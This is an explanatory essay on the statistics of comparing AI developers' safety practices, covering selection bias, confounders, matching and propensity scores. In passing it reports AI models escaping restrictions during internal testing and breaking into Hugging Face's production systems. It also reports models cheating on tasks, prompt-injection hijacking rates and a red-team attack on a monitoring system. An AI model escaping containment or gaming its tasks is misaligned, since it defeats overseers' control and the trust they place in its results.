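# Comparing safety practices across AI developers when each developer chooses what to adopt

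## Why a simple comparison of AI developers can mislead

AI developers mostly decide for themselves how to address the harm their systems might cause. Some hire outside experts to test a model before release. Some publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers the company looks for and how it will respond to them. Others pay people who report flaws, or monitor how customers use a released model. A safety practice is anything like this that a developer does to reduce harm from its AI systems. Developers that use the practice under study are adopters, and the rest are non-adopters. An obvious way to judge whether a practice works is to compare the harm from adopters' systems with the harm from non-adopters' systems. Statisticians and economists who work on causal inference, the study of how to learn about cause and effect from data, have spent half a century studying when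 to trust such a comparison.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded survey of nine leading AI companies, lists outside testers who examined a flagship model before release at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no such testing, and the institute found no public record of any for xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. If someone counted incidents and found more or fewer at the first four companies, that difference alone would not show whether the testing caused it.

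Individual cases don't show whether outside testing reduces harm, because serious incidents have occurred both at developers with outside testing on record and at those without it. OpenAI had at least five outside organisations test its flagship model, but in July 2026 its models escaped their restrictions during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. xAI's Grok had no outside testing on record and produced about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, according to one research estimate that the institute cites.

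### Practices, outcomes and units

"Outside testing" covers arrangements that have little in common. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its testers had up to three weeks, in some cases with a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's outside tests ended after staff were already using the model widely, while Meta's ended before its staff were doing so. Most outside testing is done through an external interface. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a much deeper test, in which an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside audits into four levels of assurance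 and places the best current work at the lowest. It also reports that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of tests that draw on non-public information.

Other practices vary as much. xAI runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but it excludes the model's behaviour. Anthropic's bounty pays up to $35,000 for a new technique that universally defeats its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework at 0% for third-party validation of its risk models, because the developer had promised only to involve outsiders "where appropriate". A study that records only whether a developer has a bounty or a framework groups quite different practices together, so its results will be hard to interpret even if it has no other flaws.

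A comparison of developers can also mislead because of how it measures safety. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children and AI from three public databases and reports its results as counts. Counts are a poor way to compare developers, since a company with a hundred times the users will tend to have more incidents even if each conversation is equally safe. The usual remedy is an incident rate, which divides harmful events by a measure of use, such as million user-months. Developers can also be compared by test scores, but the ranking then depends on the test. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on 62.8% of runs, the worst figure given. In the same results, two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were among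 the hardest to hijack with malicious instructions, at 2.3% and 2.5% of attempts.

That example also raises the question of whether the unit of comparison should be a company, a model or a single release. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) shows that the choice can change the result. Outside groups tested the 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro models but none of the Flash models, so Google is an adopter of outside testing if the unit is the company, and both an adopter and a non-adopter if the unit is the model. The answer changes again if the unit is the release, because the groups tested a preview of 2.5 Pro and not the version that went on general sale. Comparing Pro with Flash would also be unfair, because Google sends out its most capable models, those with the largest jumps in ability, and these may well be the riskiest. Brundage and colleagues argue for examining the company as a whole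 because harm can arise from a model that never reaches the public. The Hugging Face break-in, which began in internal testing, is an example. In what follows, the unit is the company unless a study uses another.

### What the observed difference consists of

Even after the practice, outcome and unit are settled, the comparison can give the wrong answer. The potential-outcomes framework is the standard way to see why. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, traces it to papers by the statistician Donald Rubin in the 1970s. In this framework, each developer has two potential incident rates, Y(1) with the practice and Y(0) without it. Let D equal 1 for adopters and 0 for non-adopters. The practice's effect on a developer is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because each developer either adopts the practice or doesn't. The unobserved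 rate, which the developer would have had if it had made the other choice, is called the counterfactual.

Averages are more tractable. Write E[ … | D = 1] for the average among adopters. The effect on adopters, ATT in formulas (for "average treatment effect on the treated"), is the average difference the practice made to those that adopted it:

ATT = E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 1]

The data supply the first term but not the second. What they do supply is the non-adopters' rate without the practice, E[Y(0) | D = 0], and the simple comparison puts that in the missing term's place:

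Observed difference = E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]

Now subtract the missing term and add it back, which changes nothing, and group the pieces:

Observed difference = (E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 1]) + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0])

The first bracket is the effect of the practice on the developers that adopted it. The second is selection bias, the part of the observed difference that would exist even if no developer had adopted the practice. The equation follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any data.

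Some invented numbers make it concrete. All are incidents per million user-months.

| | With the practice | Without the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 6 (observed) | 8 (counterfactual) |
| Non-adopters | 4.5 (counterfactual) | 5 (observed) |

The practice lowered adopters' incident rate from 8 to 6, an effect of −2. Without it, adopters would have had a higher rate than non-adopters, 8 compared with 5, so selection bias is +3. An analyst who compares only the observed rates of 6 and 5 sees the sum of the two, −2 + 3 = +1, and concludes that adopters do worse. The practice looks harmful even though it prevented a quarter of adopters' incidents.

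The bias can also make a practice look more effective than it is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that adopters are careful in every respect and would have a rate of 3 with or without the practice, while non-adopters have a rate of 5. The comparison would show a reduction of 2 even though the practice had no effect. The direction of the bias among AI developers depends on how adopters differ from non-adopters in size, models, users and other ways.

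More data of the same kind would only measure the mixture of effect and bias more precisely, without separating the two. *The Experimental Ideal* illustrates this with a 2005 survey in which Americans rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, and the 90,049 who had not averaged 2.07. The gap is nearly 59 times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The likelier explanation is that people who went to hospital were less healthy to begin with, although hospitals might make people sicker.

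### The effect on adopters and the effect of a universal rule

Even if an analyst could recover the −2, that figure would measure only how much the practice helped the companies that chose it. A legislator considering whether to make the practice compulsory needs to know how it would affect the other companies, because adopters already do what the rule would require. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) distinguishes the average effects on treated units (here, adopters), untreated units (non-adopters) and all units. In the table, the practice would take non-adopters from 5 to 4.5, an effect of only −0.5. With four adopters and five non-adopters, each counted once, the average effect over all nine is about −1.2. Promising the legislator a reduction of 2 at each newly covered company would overstate the benefit fourfold.

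One reason to expect such a gap is that companies tend to adopt a practice when they think they will gain from it, while a company that tests only because it must may treat testing as a formality. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and that the supply of competent auditors may not grow fast enough to maintain quality. If so, the practice would be weaker under a universal rule than it was among the developers that chose it. The gap could also run the other way, because a developer that has never let outsiders examine its models may have many flaws that are easy to find.

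A simple comparison can also mislead because of spillovers, which are effects of one developer's practice on harm at another developer. If testing leads an adopter to tighten its safeguards, some people intent on misuse may move to a competitor. If testers publish what they find, competitors may fix the same flaw without running their own tests. The notation above excludes both effects because it assumes that each unit's two outcomes are well defined and unaffected by other units' choices, an assumption that *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) credits to Rubin. A practice defined as vaguely as "has a framework" may not meet the first of these conditions. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) adds a spillover term to the equation and finds that many combinations of direct effect and spillover produce the same observed difference.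 For example, the 5 at non-adopters in the table might include no spillover, or it might be 4 plus 1 displaced from the adopters. The comparison cannot distinguish these cases, but the difference matters a good deal for policy because a universal rule would leave no untested competitor for the misuse to move to.

### What randomisation would do

If a coin toss decided which developers had to use the practice, selection bias would be zero on average. The coin takes no account of how risky a company is, so the rate that assigned companies would have had without the practice, E[Y(0) | D = 1], has the same expected value as the rate at the others, E[Y(0) | D = 0], and the second bracket vanishes. *A First Course in Causal Inference* stresses that this balances the potential outcomes themselves, which is a stronger guarantee than balance on the characteristics someone happened to measure. Without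 randomisation the bias has no ceiling when the outcome has none, and an incident rate has none. (With nine companies a single toss could still produce lopsided groups. "On average" refers to all the ways the coins might have fallen.)

Nobody assigns safety practices to AI companies at random. Developers mostly choose for themselves. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy of outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI's of using it "when available and feasible". Laws that require a practice tend to cover a whole class of companies at once. From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer, meaning roughly the biggest of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to hire an outside auditor each year. A statute that exempted half of them at random would be hard to defend. A single developer could learn something by randomly choosing which of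 its minor releases to send out for outside evaluation, but Google usually sends out its most capable models.

### Four responses

Researchers who cannot assign safety practices at random have used four main approaches, and they disagree largely about which unprovable assumption is the least bad.

Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum, also a statistician, developed a method of adjusting for measured differences. The analyst compares adopters with non-adopters that are similar in size, users, model capability and anything else that influences both adoption and harm. In the invented example, this means finding non-adopters whose rate without the practice is 8 rather than 5. The method works if, among developers that are similar on these measures, the decision to adopt is unrelated to the harm they would cause without the practice. That condition would fail if a company adopted the practice because it privately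 knew its next model was dangerous.

Economists with repeated observations of the same units, known as panel data, prefer to compare changes over time, as Orley Ashenfelter and David Card did in their studies of job-training programmes. If the adopters' figure fell from 8 to 6 after they took up the practice, while the non-adopters' figure stayed at 5, the permanent gap of 3 cancels out and the estimated effect is −2. However, *Selection and parallel trends* (2022) shows that when units choose on the basis of temporary shocks, this method needs strong restrictions on how outcomes move over time. A developer that commissions testing after an unusually bad quarter would probably have improved anyway, but the method would attribute the improvement to the testing.

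Angrist, Guido Imbens and others in what economists call the design-based school prefer to wait for an outside event, unrelated to developers' own risk, that changes which of them adopt a practice. A new legal duty that applies to some companies but narrowly excludes similar ones might serve. Such an event comes closest to random assignment, but it shows the practice's effect only for the developers whose behaviour it changed, and there may be no suitable event for the practice being studied.

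The economists Edward Leamer and Charles Manski argue for more cautious claims. Leamer showed how far published estimates can swing with the analyst's choice of assumptions, and Manski reports the whole range of effects that the data and a few defensible assumptions allow. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes using Manski's method on AI incident databases, where the range widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* goes further and reports only associations, with no causal estimate, because its incident accounts are observational and uneven. A range can be too wide to show whether a practice helped. If the only assumption about the adopters in the table is that their rate without the practice would have been between 4 and 10, the effect could be anywhere from +2 to −4.

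## How developers that adopt safety practices differ from the rest

All four approaches depend on why some developers adopt a safety practice and others don't. The two main theories of who volunteers predict opposite errors in a simple comparison.

One theory is that careful developers volunteer for safety practices. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly loses little by letting outsiders test them, and it can show customers and regulators that it is careful, which they can't easily check for themselves. A careless developer would have to spend much more to get a good result, so it doesn't volunteer. Economists call this signalling. If the theory is right, adopters would have caused less harm than non-adopters even without the practice, and simply comparing the two groups makes the practice look more effective than it is.

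The other theory is that riskier firms adopt safety practices to look responsible. Developers that expect lawsuits, bad press or new regulation have the most to gain from this, and in the American chemical industry, dirtier firms were more likely to join a voluntary programme. If so, adopters would have caused more harm than non-adopters had neither group adopted the practice, and comparing the two groups would hide some or all of its benefit.

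In the invented figures below, which are incidents per million user-months, the practice prevents 2 incidents at adopters in both rows.

| Who adopts | Adopters without the practice (counterfactual) | Adopters with it (observed) | Non-adopters (observed) | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 4 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Risky firms | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

An analyst would report twice the true effect if careful firms adopt, and no effect at all if risky firms do.

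Adopting a safety practice signals that a developer is careful only if careless developers would find the practice hard to imitate, and signing a pledge takes almost no effort. The French developer Mistral has signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In November 2026 it joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA says the call lacks force. Yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists Mistral among six companies that promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a safety framework and hadn't done so, and the Future of Life Institute gave it the lowest score of the nine companies in its index. Outside testing is harder to fake. The four companies with such testing on record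 hold the top four places in the index, though part of that pattern is built in because the index gives credit for outside testing.

The same programme can attract both developers that expect to follow the rules and developers that think they may break them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs the Code gets less paperwork and more legal certainty, which any developer would like. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. Less scrutiny and smaller fines are worth most to developers that think they may break the rules.

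### What AI developers have signed and disclosed

The most detailed study of a voluntary AI programme covers eight commitments that the White House secured from leading companies in 2023, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) and paying outsiders who report weaknesses. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, based on what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

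The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups of signers had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. That would support the careful-firm theory.

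However, the two patterns overlap almost entirely, because six of the seven early signers belong to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, which is below the average for the September group. Early signing therefore adds little information beyond Forum membership. Membership is also hard to interpret, because the Forum may have raised its members' scores as well as attracting companies that would have scored well anyway. It publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments.

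Since all 16 companies signed, the study cannot compare signatories with non-signatories, but it does compare pledges with publicly documented practices. Every company had promised to involve independent experts in red-teaming, and the researchers found adequate public evidence of this at only eight. They gave a zero wherever they found no such evidence, so a company that tests in secret gets the same score as one that doesn't test. The scores don't measure whether the testing reduced harm.

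The Future of Life Institute's index covers more ground but has similar limits. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, with 4.0 equal to an A. Anthropic scored highest (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). The institute acknowledges difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. xAI's score fell from 1.17 in the December 2025 edition to 0.65 in this one. However, xAI failed to return the institute's questionnaire for the first time, and the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use, so some of the fall may reflect changes in disclosure or scoring rather than safety practices.

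If an analyst used the index score to measure adoption and then compared it with incidents, incidents would affect both sides of the comparison. The panel considered incidents as well as test results when grading current harms, one of the six graded areas, and gave xAI an F there partly because of the sexualised images that Grok produced.

The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as the voluntary system eroding before governments have put a durable alternative in place. A dataset that records only whether a company has a safety framework would not show the change, because all four still have one.

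The set of companies that have adopted the EU Code depends on when someone looks. Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories in August 2025. One copy of the European Commission's list has 28 names, and a more recent one has 21. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief said the Code created legal uncertainty and that some of its measures went far beyond the law, Euronews reported. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter and, TechInformed reported, called the rest overreach. No Chinese developer is on the list.

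The four companies in the index that signed the whole Code average about 1.8, and the four that signed none of it average about 0.9. A little of this gap exists because signing counts towards the index. More importantly, non-signatories must still obey the same law. The European Commission requires them to demonstrate compliance by other means, and it accepts that signatories may need time to put the Code's measures in place. The comparison is therefore between two ways of complying with the same law, and some signatories may not have started on theirs.

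### From characteristics to bias

Differences between developers can distort a comparison, as a diagram with arrows for causes can show. An arrow from adoption to harm represents the effect the analyst wants to measure. If a characteristic of the developer, such as its number of users, has one arrow to adoption and another to harm, it is a confounder. A confounder makes adoption and harm correlated even if the practice has no effect on harm.

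The direction of the bias depends on how a characteristic affects both adoption and harm. If a characteristic makes adoption more likely, the comparison understates the practice's benefit when the characteristic also raises harm and exaggerates it when the characteristic lowers harm. Both results reverse if the characteristic makes adoption less likely.

Other differences between developers result from adopting a practice and in turn affect harm. For example, testers may find a flaw that leads the developer to add a safeguard, which then reduces harm. An analyst who compared only developers with equal safeguards would leave that benefit out of the estimate. A few characteristics can be both a cause and a result of adoption. Business customers may push a developer to hire auditors, and a good audit may then bring in more business customers.

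**Number of users.** Developers with more users have more reason to adopt a safety practice. Incidents also rise with use, so comparing raw incident counts hides the practice's benefit. Dividing incidents by the amount of use removes most of this bias, though some may remain if criminals put more effort into attacking widely used systems.

Developers with more capable models have more reason to commission testing, but their models can also do more damage. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks, in some cases for under $50 a run. For harms like these, comparing developers understates the benefit of a safety practice, because those that adopt it tend to have more dangerous models. For everyday failures, the comparison may overstate the benefit if more capable models are also more reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic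 models took the seven best places in Gray Swan's tests of how often models cheat on tasks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Developers differ in whether they publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Once the weights are published, anyone can run the model on their own computers, and the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. This rules out some safety practices and makes others less useful. Open models were also generally easier to manipulate in Gray Swan's tests, where hidden instructions hijacked an open Nvidia model in 94.3% of cases. Developers that don't publish weights would then adopt more safety practices and have fewer failures, which would make the practices look more effective than they are.

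Openness can have the reverse effect when the outcome is transparency. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI models for German public administration, found average transparency scores of 27.6 for signatories of the EU Code and 26.3 for others. Open releases by non-signatories plausibly explain part of why the gap is so small, since publishing a model reveals a good deal about it. The Code might therefore have done more for transparency than the 1.3-point gap suggests, or signatories might already have been more open about other things before they signed.

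**Revenue and staff.** Outside testing takes money and employees' time. A company that can afford it can usually also afford more security engineers, who would reduce harm even without the testing. Comparing companies that use outside testing with those that don't therefore exaggerates its benefit. Wealth doesn't guarantee adoption, as Apple's 13% shows. Large companies also publish more, which can raise their scores for disclosed practice. Partly for this reason, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded only the frameworks themselves.

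**Business customers or consumers.** Businesses often ask suppliers for evidence of safety, and they supervise how employees use a product. Consumer chatbots reach children and people in distress, and families have sued OpenAI over deaths that they say its chatbot contributed to. If developers that sell mainly to businesses adopt more safety practices, comparing developers exaggerates a practice's benefit. The White House scores give reason to doubt that they do adopt more. IBM and Salesforce, which sell mostly to businesses, scored 53% and 50%, compared with 77% for Google and 67% for Meta. If consumer companies adopt more, the comparison understates the benefit.

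**Country and regulation.** The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflected Chinese regulation. If national rules reduce harm at companies that adopt few voluntary practices, comparing them with adopters understates the benefit of those practices. In the United States and Europe, regulation could have the opposite effect. Five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, and if the same laws also forced them to make other improvements, the frameworks would look more effective than they are.

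It may soon be impossible to separate the effects of outside auditing from those of a developer's country. In September 2026, AI companies signed a White House accord that Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described as "morally binding". On December 3, the White House announced that SpaceX (the owner of xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they do, every American company in the index will have one. Only three Chinese companies and Mistral might still lack one, so any difference in harm between audited and unaudited companies could equally be due to country.

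**Public scrutiny.** Companies in the news adopt practices to protect their reputations, but journalists also find more of their incidents, which makes the practices look less effective than they are (see the section on bias in incident reports below). If scrutiny also makes staff more careful, it reduces actual harm and makes the practices look more effective. Adoption can also affect how much scrutiny a company gets. Code signatories were promised lighter treatment, though the promise evidently has limits, because the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents in November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

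**Safety culture** is the willingness of leaders and staff to give up speed or profit for safety. It makes adoption more likely and should reduce harm in many ways unrelated to the practice under study, so it makes the practice look more beneficial than it is. It is the hardest of the eight to measure. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

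There is no reason for these biases to cancel out. The net bias could be positive or negative, and it could differ from one practice to another.

### Surveys of why companies adopt

Some survey evidence links safety practices to company culture. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, surveyed 303 people in product management who used generative AI at work or built it into products. About 47% had taken steps to protect data privacy, 25.4% had audited AI tools and 14.2% had done red-teaming or similar testing. Roughly a fifth had done none of the practices the survey listed. Commitment from leaders, written principles and company policies each predicted every practice, after adjustment for firm size and industry. Clear incentives predicted audits and testing but not privacy protection, which employees can manage without much support from management.

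The largest association was between red-teaming and having a policy on generative AI, with an odds ratio of 14.4. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this ratio doesn't mean that people at companies with a policy were 14 times as likely to do red-teaming. If 4% of people at companies without a policy did red-teaming (an invented figure), their odds would be 4 to 96. Odds 14.4 times as high correspond to a probability of about 38%, which is roughly nine times 4%.

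These results fit the idea that companies adopt safety practices when their leaders care about safety, and adjusting for size and industry would not remove that difference. But they don't establish what causes adoption. The same people reported both the conditions and the practices at one time, so some companies may have written a policy after their staff began testing. Most respondents also worked outside the technology industry, in fields such as manufacturing and retail, and may have little in common with people at a frontier developer.

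The wider literature has the same gap. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people doing this work. Of these, 106 relied mainly on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia, so there is little evidence about why Chinese developers do or don't adopt safety practices. The review describes growing awareness and uneven support from employers. It covers how people carry out safety practices much more than how much harm the practices prevent.

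### When harm comes before adoption

Harm can also cause adoption. For example, a developer may hire outside testers because it has just had an embarrassing incident. Economists call this reverse causation. In the diagram, it is an arrow from last year's harm to this year's adoption.

In 2026, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access". IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The December agreement at the White House included controls to stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways, as they had at Hugging Face. The timing suggests a reaction to the break-in, but Altman was also responding to a rival, and companies do copy each other.

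Suppose a developer has nine incidents from January to June, hires testers in July and has three more incidents by December. A rival with the same amount of use never hires testers and has five incidents in each half of the year. The adopter has 12 incidents for the year and the non-adopter has 10, so testing appears to go with more harm, even though nine of the adopter's 12 incidents happened before testing began.

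Dating both adoption and harm solves only part of the problem. If the early incidents came from a lasting weakness, the adopter may still have more incidents than its rival after July, and the comparison hides the benefit of the practice. If they were bad luck, the adopter's record would have improved anyway. It is also unclear which date counts as adoption. The White House signatories made their promise on December 3, have until December 31 to hire an auditor and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. An incident in mid-December would fall after adoption if the first date is used and before it if either of the others is.

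Rising risk can also lead a developer to abandon a practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits on cyber capabilities. The final framework, published that August, no longer contained them. Whatever xAI's reasons were, if developers tend to drop a practice once their models become too risky to comply with it, the developers that still follow it will be the safer ones, and the practice will appear to have made them safer.

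## Comparing similar developers: matching and weighting

Analysts can measure many of the characteristics that distort comparisons of AI developers, such as number of users, revenue, country and whether a company publishes its models' weights. They can adjust for these characteristics by comparing each adopter only with non-adopters that are similar to it on all of them, which removes the resulting bias.

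The argument for comparing similar developers is strongest when the list of characteristics includes everything that affects both adoption and harm. Two developers that match on every characteristic may still make different choices, but only for reasons unrelated to harm. For example, one company's budget may have closed a month too early, or the testers it wanted may have had no free staff. Adoption among such developers is close to random, so comparing those that adopted the practice with those that didn't reveals its effect. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, describes the aim as replicating a randomised experiment as closely as possible.

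Adjustment also has practical advantages. It doesn't need a lucky outside event or, in its simplest form, a long run of data. The analyst can choose the comparison group before looking at any incident figures, which makes it harder to pick the group that gives a welcome answer. Even an incomplete list of characteristics may remove part of the bias from a missing one, because characteristics tend to go together. For example, nobody has a good measure of safety culture, but a company with a strong one probably employs more safety staff, whom an analyst can count.

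### The two assumptions

Write X for a developer's measured characteristics. As before, D is 1 for adopters and 0 for non-adopters, and Y(1) and Y(0) are a developer's incident rates with and without the practice. The assumption of no unmeasured confounding is

(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ D | X

where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and the bar means "given". Among developers with the same X, knowing which ones adopted would reveal nothing about the rates they would have with or without the practice. The other assumption, overlap, is

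0 < P(D = 1 | X) < 1

for every X that occurs. Whatever a developer's characteristics, it must have had some chance of adopting and some chance of not adopting. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, call the two conditions together strongly ignorable treatment assignment.

The effect on adopters needs a little less. Only the adopters' rate without the practice is missing, so Y(0) alone has to be independent of adoption given X, and P(D = 1 | X) has to be below 1 but may be 0. Under those conditions, adopters with a given X would have had the same average rate without the practice as non-adopters with that X actually had:

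E[Y(0) | X, D = 1] = E[Y(0) | X, D = 0]

We can estimate the right-hand side from the data. Averaging it over the adopters' characteristics gives the missing term, and subtracting that average from the adopters' observed rate gives the ATT.

An analyst can check overlap by looking for non-adopters that resemble each adopter. No amount of the same data can confirm that there is no unmeasured confounding, because that assumption concerns the rates adopters would have had if they had not adopted. (Comparisons with randomised experiments and sensitivity analysis, both discussed below, give some idea of how much an unmeasured confounder could matter.)

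### Stratification

The simplest way to adjust is to sort developers into groups, or strata, with similar characteristics. The invented example below has 20 developers, and use is the only confounder. The figures are incidents per million user-months.

| | Adopters | Non-adopters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily used | 8 developers at 10 | 2 developers at 14 | −4 |
| Lightly used | 2 developers at 2 | 8 developers at 3 | −1 |
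| All | 8.4 | 5.2 | +3.2 |

Adopters do better in both strata but worse overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. It happens because eight of the ten adopters are heavily used, and heavily used developers have more incidents per user-month whether they adopt or not.

To estimate the effect on adopters, the analyst averages the differences within strata, weighting each by the fraction of all adopters that belong to that stratum: 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × (−1) = −3.4. Without the practice, adopters would have averaged 11.8 instead of 8.4. Selection bias was therefore 11.8 − 5.2 = +6.6, which made a benefit of 3.4 look like a harm of 3.2.

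We can answer other questions by weighting the same two differences differently. Weighting them by the non-adopters' shares gives −1.6, which a legislator would want to know before extending the practice to the remaining companies. Weighting them by the shares among all 20 developers gives −2.5.

Stratification becomes impractical as the list of characteristics grows. The eight characteristics from the previous section, each reduced to a yes or no, would define 2⁸ = 256 strata. With nine companies, at least 247 strata would be empty, and few of the rest would contain both an adopter and a non-adopter. Reducing a characteristic to yes or no also hides differences, since a "heavily used" stratum might include one company with 20 million users and another with 800 million.

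### Nearest-neighbour matching

Matching compares each adopter with the most similar non-adopter, so it doesn't need fixed strata. The analyst first defines a distance between developers, for example by putting users, revenue and model capability on a common scale and adding up the differences. The analyst then subtracts the closest non-adopter's incident rate from each adopter's and averages the results over all adopters.

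The estimate can depend on how the matching is done. Suppose an analyst matches the ten adopters in the table and uses each non-adopter only once. Only two non-adopters are heavily used, so six heavily used adopters are paired with lightly used companies. All ten non-adopters end up in the comparison group, so the estimate is +3.2, the same as without matching.

One remedy is to set a maximum distance, called a caliper, and drop any adopter without a close enough match. That leaves two heavily used pairs and two lightly used pairs, with an average difference of −2.5. But this figure describes only four adopters, and it understates the effect on all ten because the dropped companies benefit most.

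The analyst could instead let each non-adopter serve as a match several times. The estimate is then −3.4, but two companies supply 80% of the comparison. If a bad year had given one of those two a rate of 20 instead of 14, the estimate would change to −5.8. Rosenbaum and Rubin describe matching for an easier setting, where the analyst draws a modest comparison group from "a large reservoir of potential controls". There are very few untested frontier developers to draw from.

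### The propensity score

Matching on many characteristics at once is hard because two developers are rarely close on all of them. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that it is enough to match on one number, the propensity score, which is the probability that a developer adopts given its measured characteristics:

e(X) = P(D = 1 | X)

Their first result is that among developers with the same score, adopters and non-adopters have the same distribution of X. Suppose 30 developers each had a 60% chance of adopting. Ten are large companies with consumer products and 20 are small companies with business customers. If adoption follows the probabilities, six of the large companies and 12 of the small ones adopt. Large companies then make up a third of the adopters (6 of 18) and a third of the non-adopters (4 of 12), so size cannot distort the comparison, even though nobody matched on size.

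A further theorem carries this over to harm. If there is no unmeasured confounding given X, there is none given e(X) either. The proof takes one line:

P(D = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), e(X)) = E[P(D = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), X) | Y(0), Y(1), e(X)] = E[e(X) | Y(0), Y(1), e(X)] = e(X)

The first step averages over all the developers that share a score. The second uses the assumption that, given X, adoption is independent of the potential incident rates, so the inner probability is e(X). The result doesn't depend on Y(0) or Y(1), so adoption is also independent of the potential incident rates given the score. Analysts can therefore match or stratify on the score alone.

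The theorem guarantees balance across a group, not within each pair. A large consumer company and a small supplier to businesses may both have a score of 0.6 but still be a poor match, and with only a handful of pairs, such mismatches may not average out. The score also doesn't balance characteristics that are missing from X.

Nobody knows the true score in practice, so analysts usually estimate it with logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Rosenbaum and Rubin point out that some model is necessary because, if every developer has a unique combination of characteristics, the share of adopters among developers exactly like any one of them is either 0% or 100%. Analysts test the model by checking whether adopters and non-adopters look alike after matching. If adopters still have more users, the analyst revises the model and matches again. Predicting very accurately who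 adopts is a problem, because scores near 0 and 1 mean that there are hardly any comparable developers.

### Weighting and doubly robust estimation

Inverse-probability weighting keeps every developer but changes how much each one counts. To estimate the effect on adopters, it gives each adopter a weight of 1 and each non-adopter a weight of e(X) / (1 − e(X)), so non-adopters that more closely resemble adopters count more.

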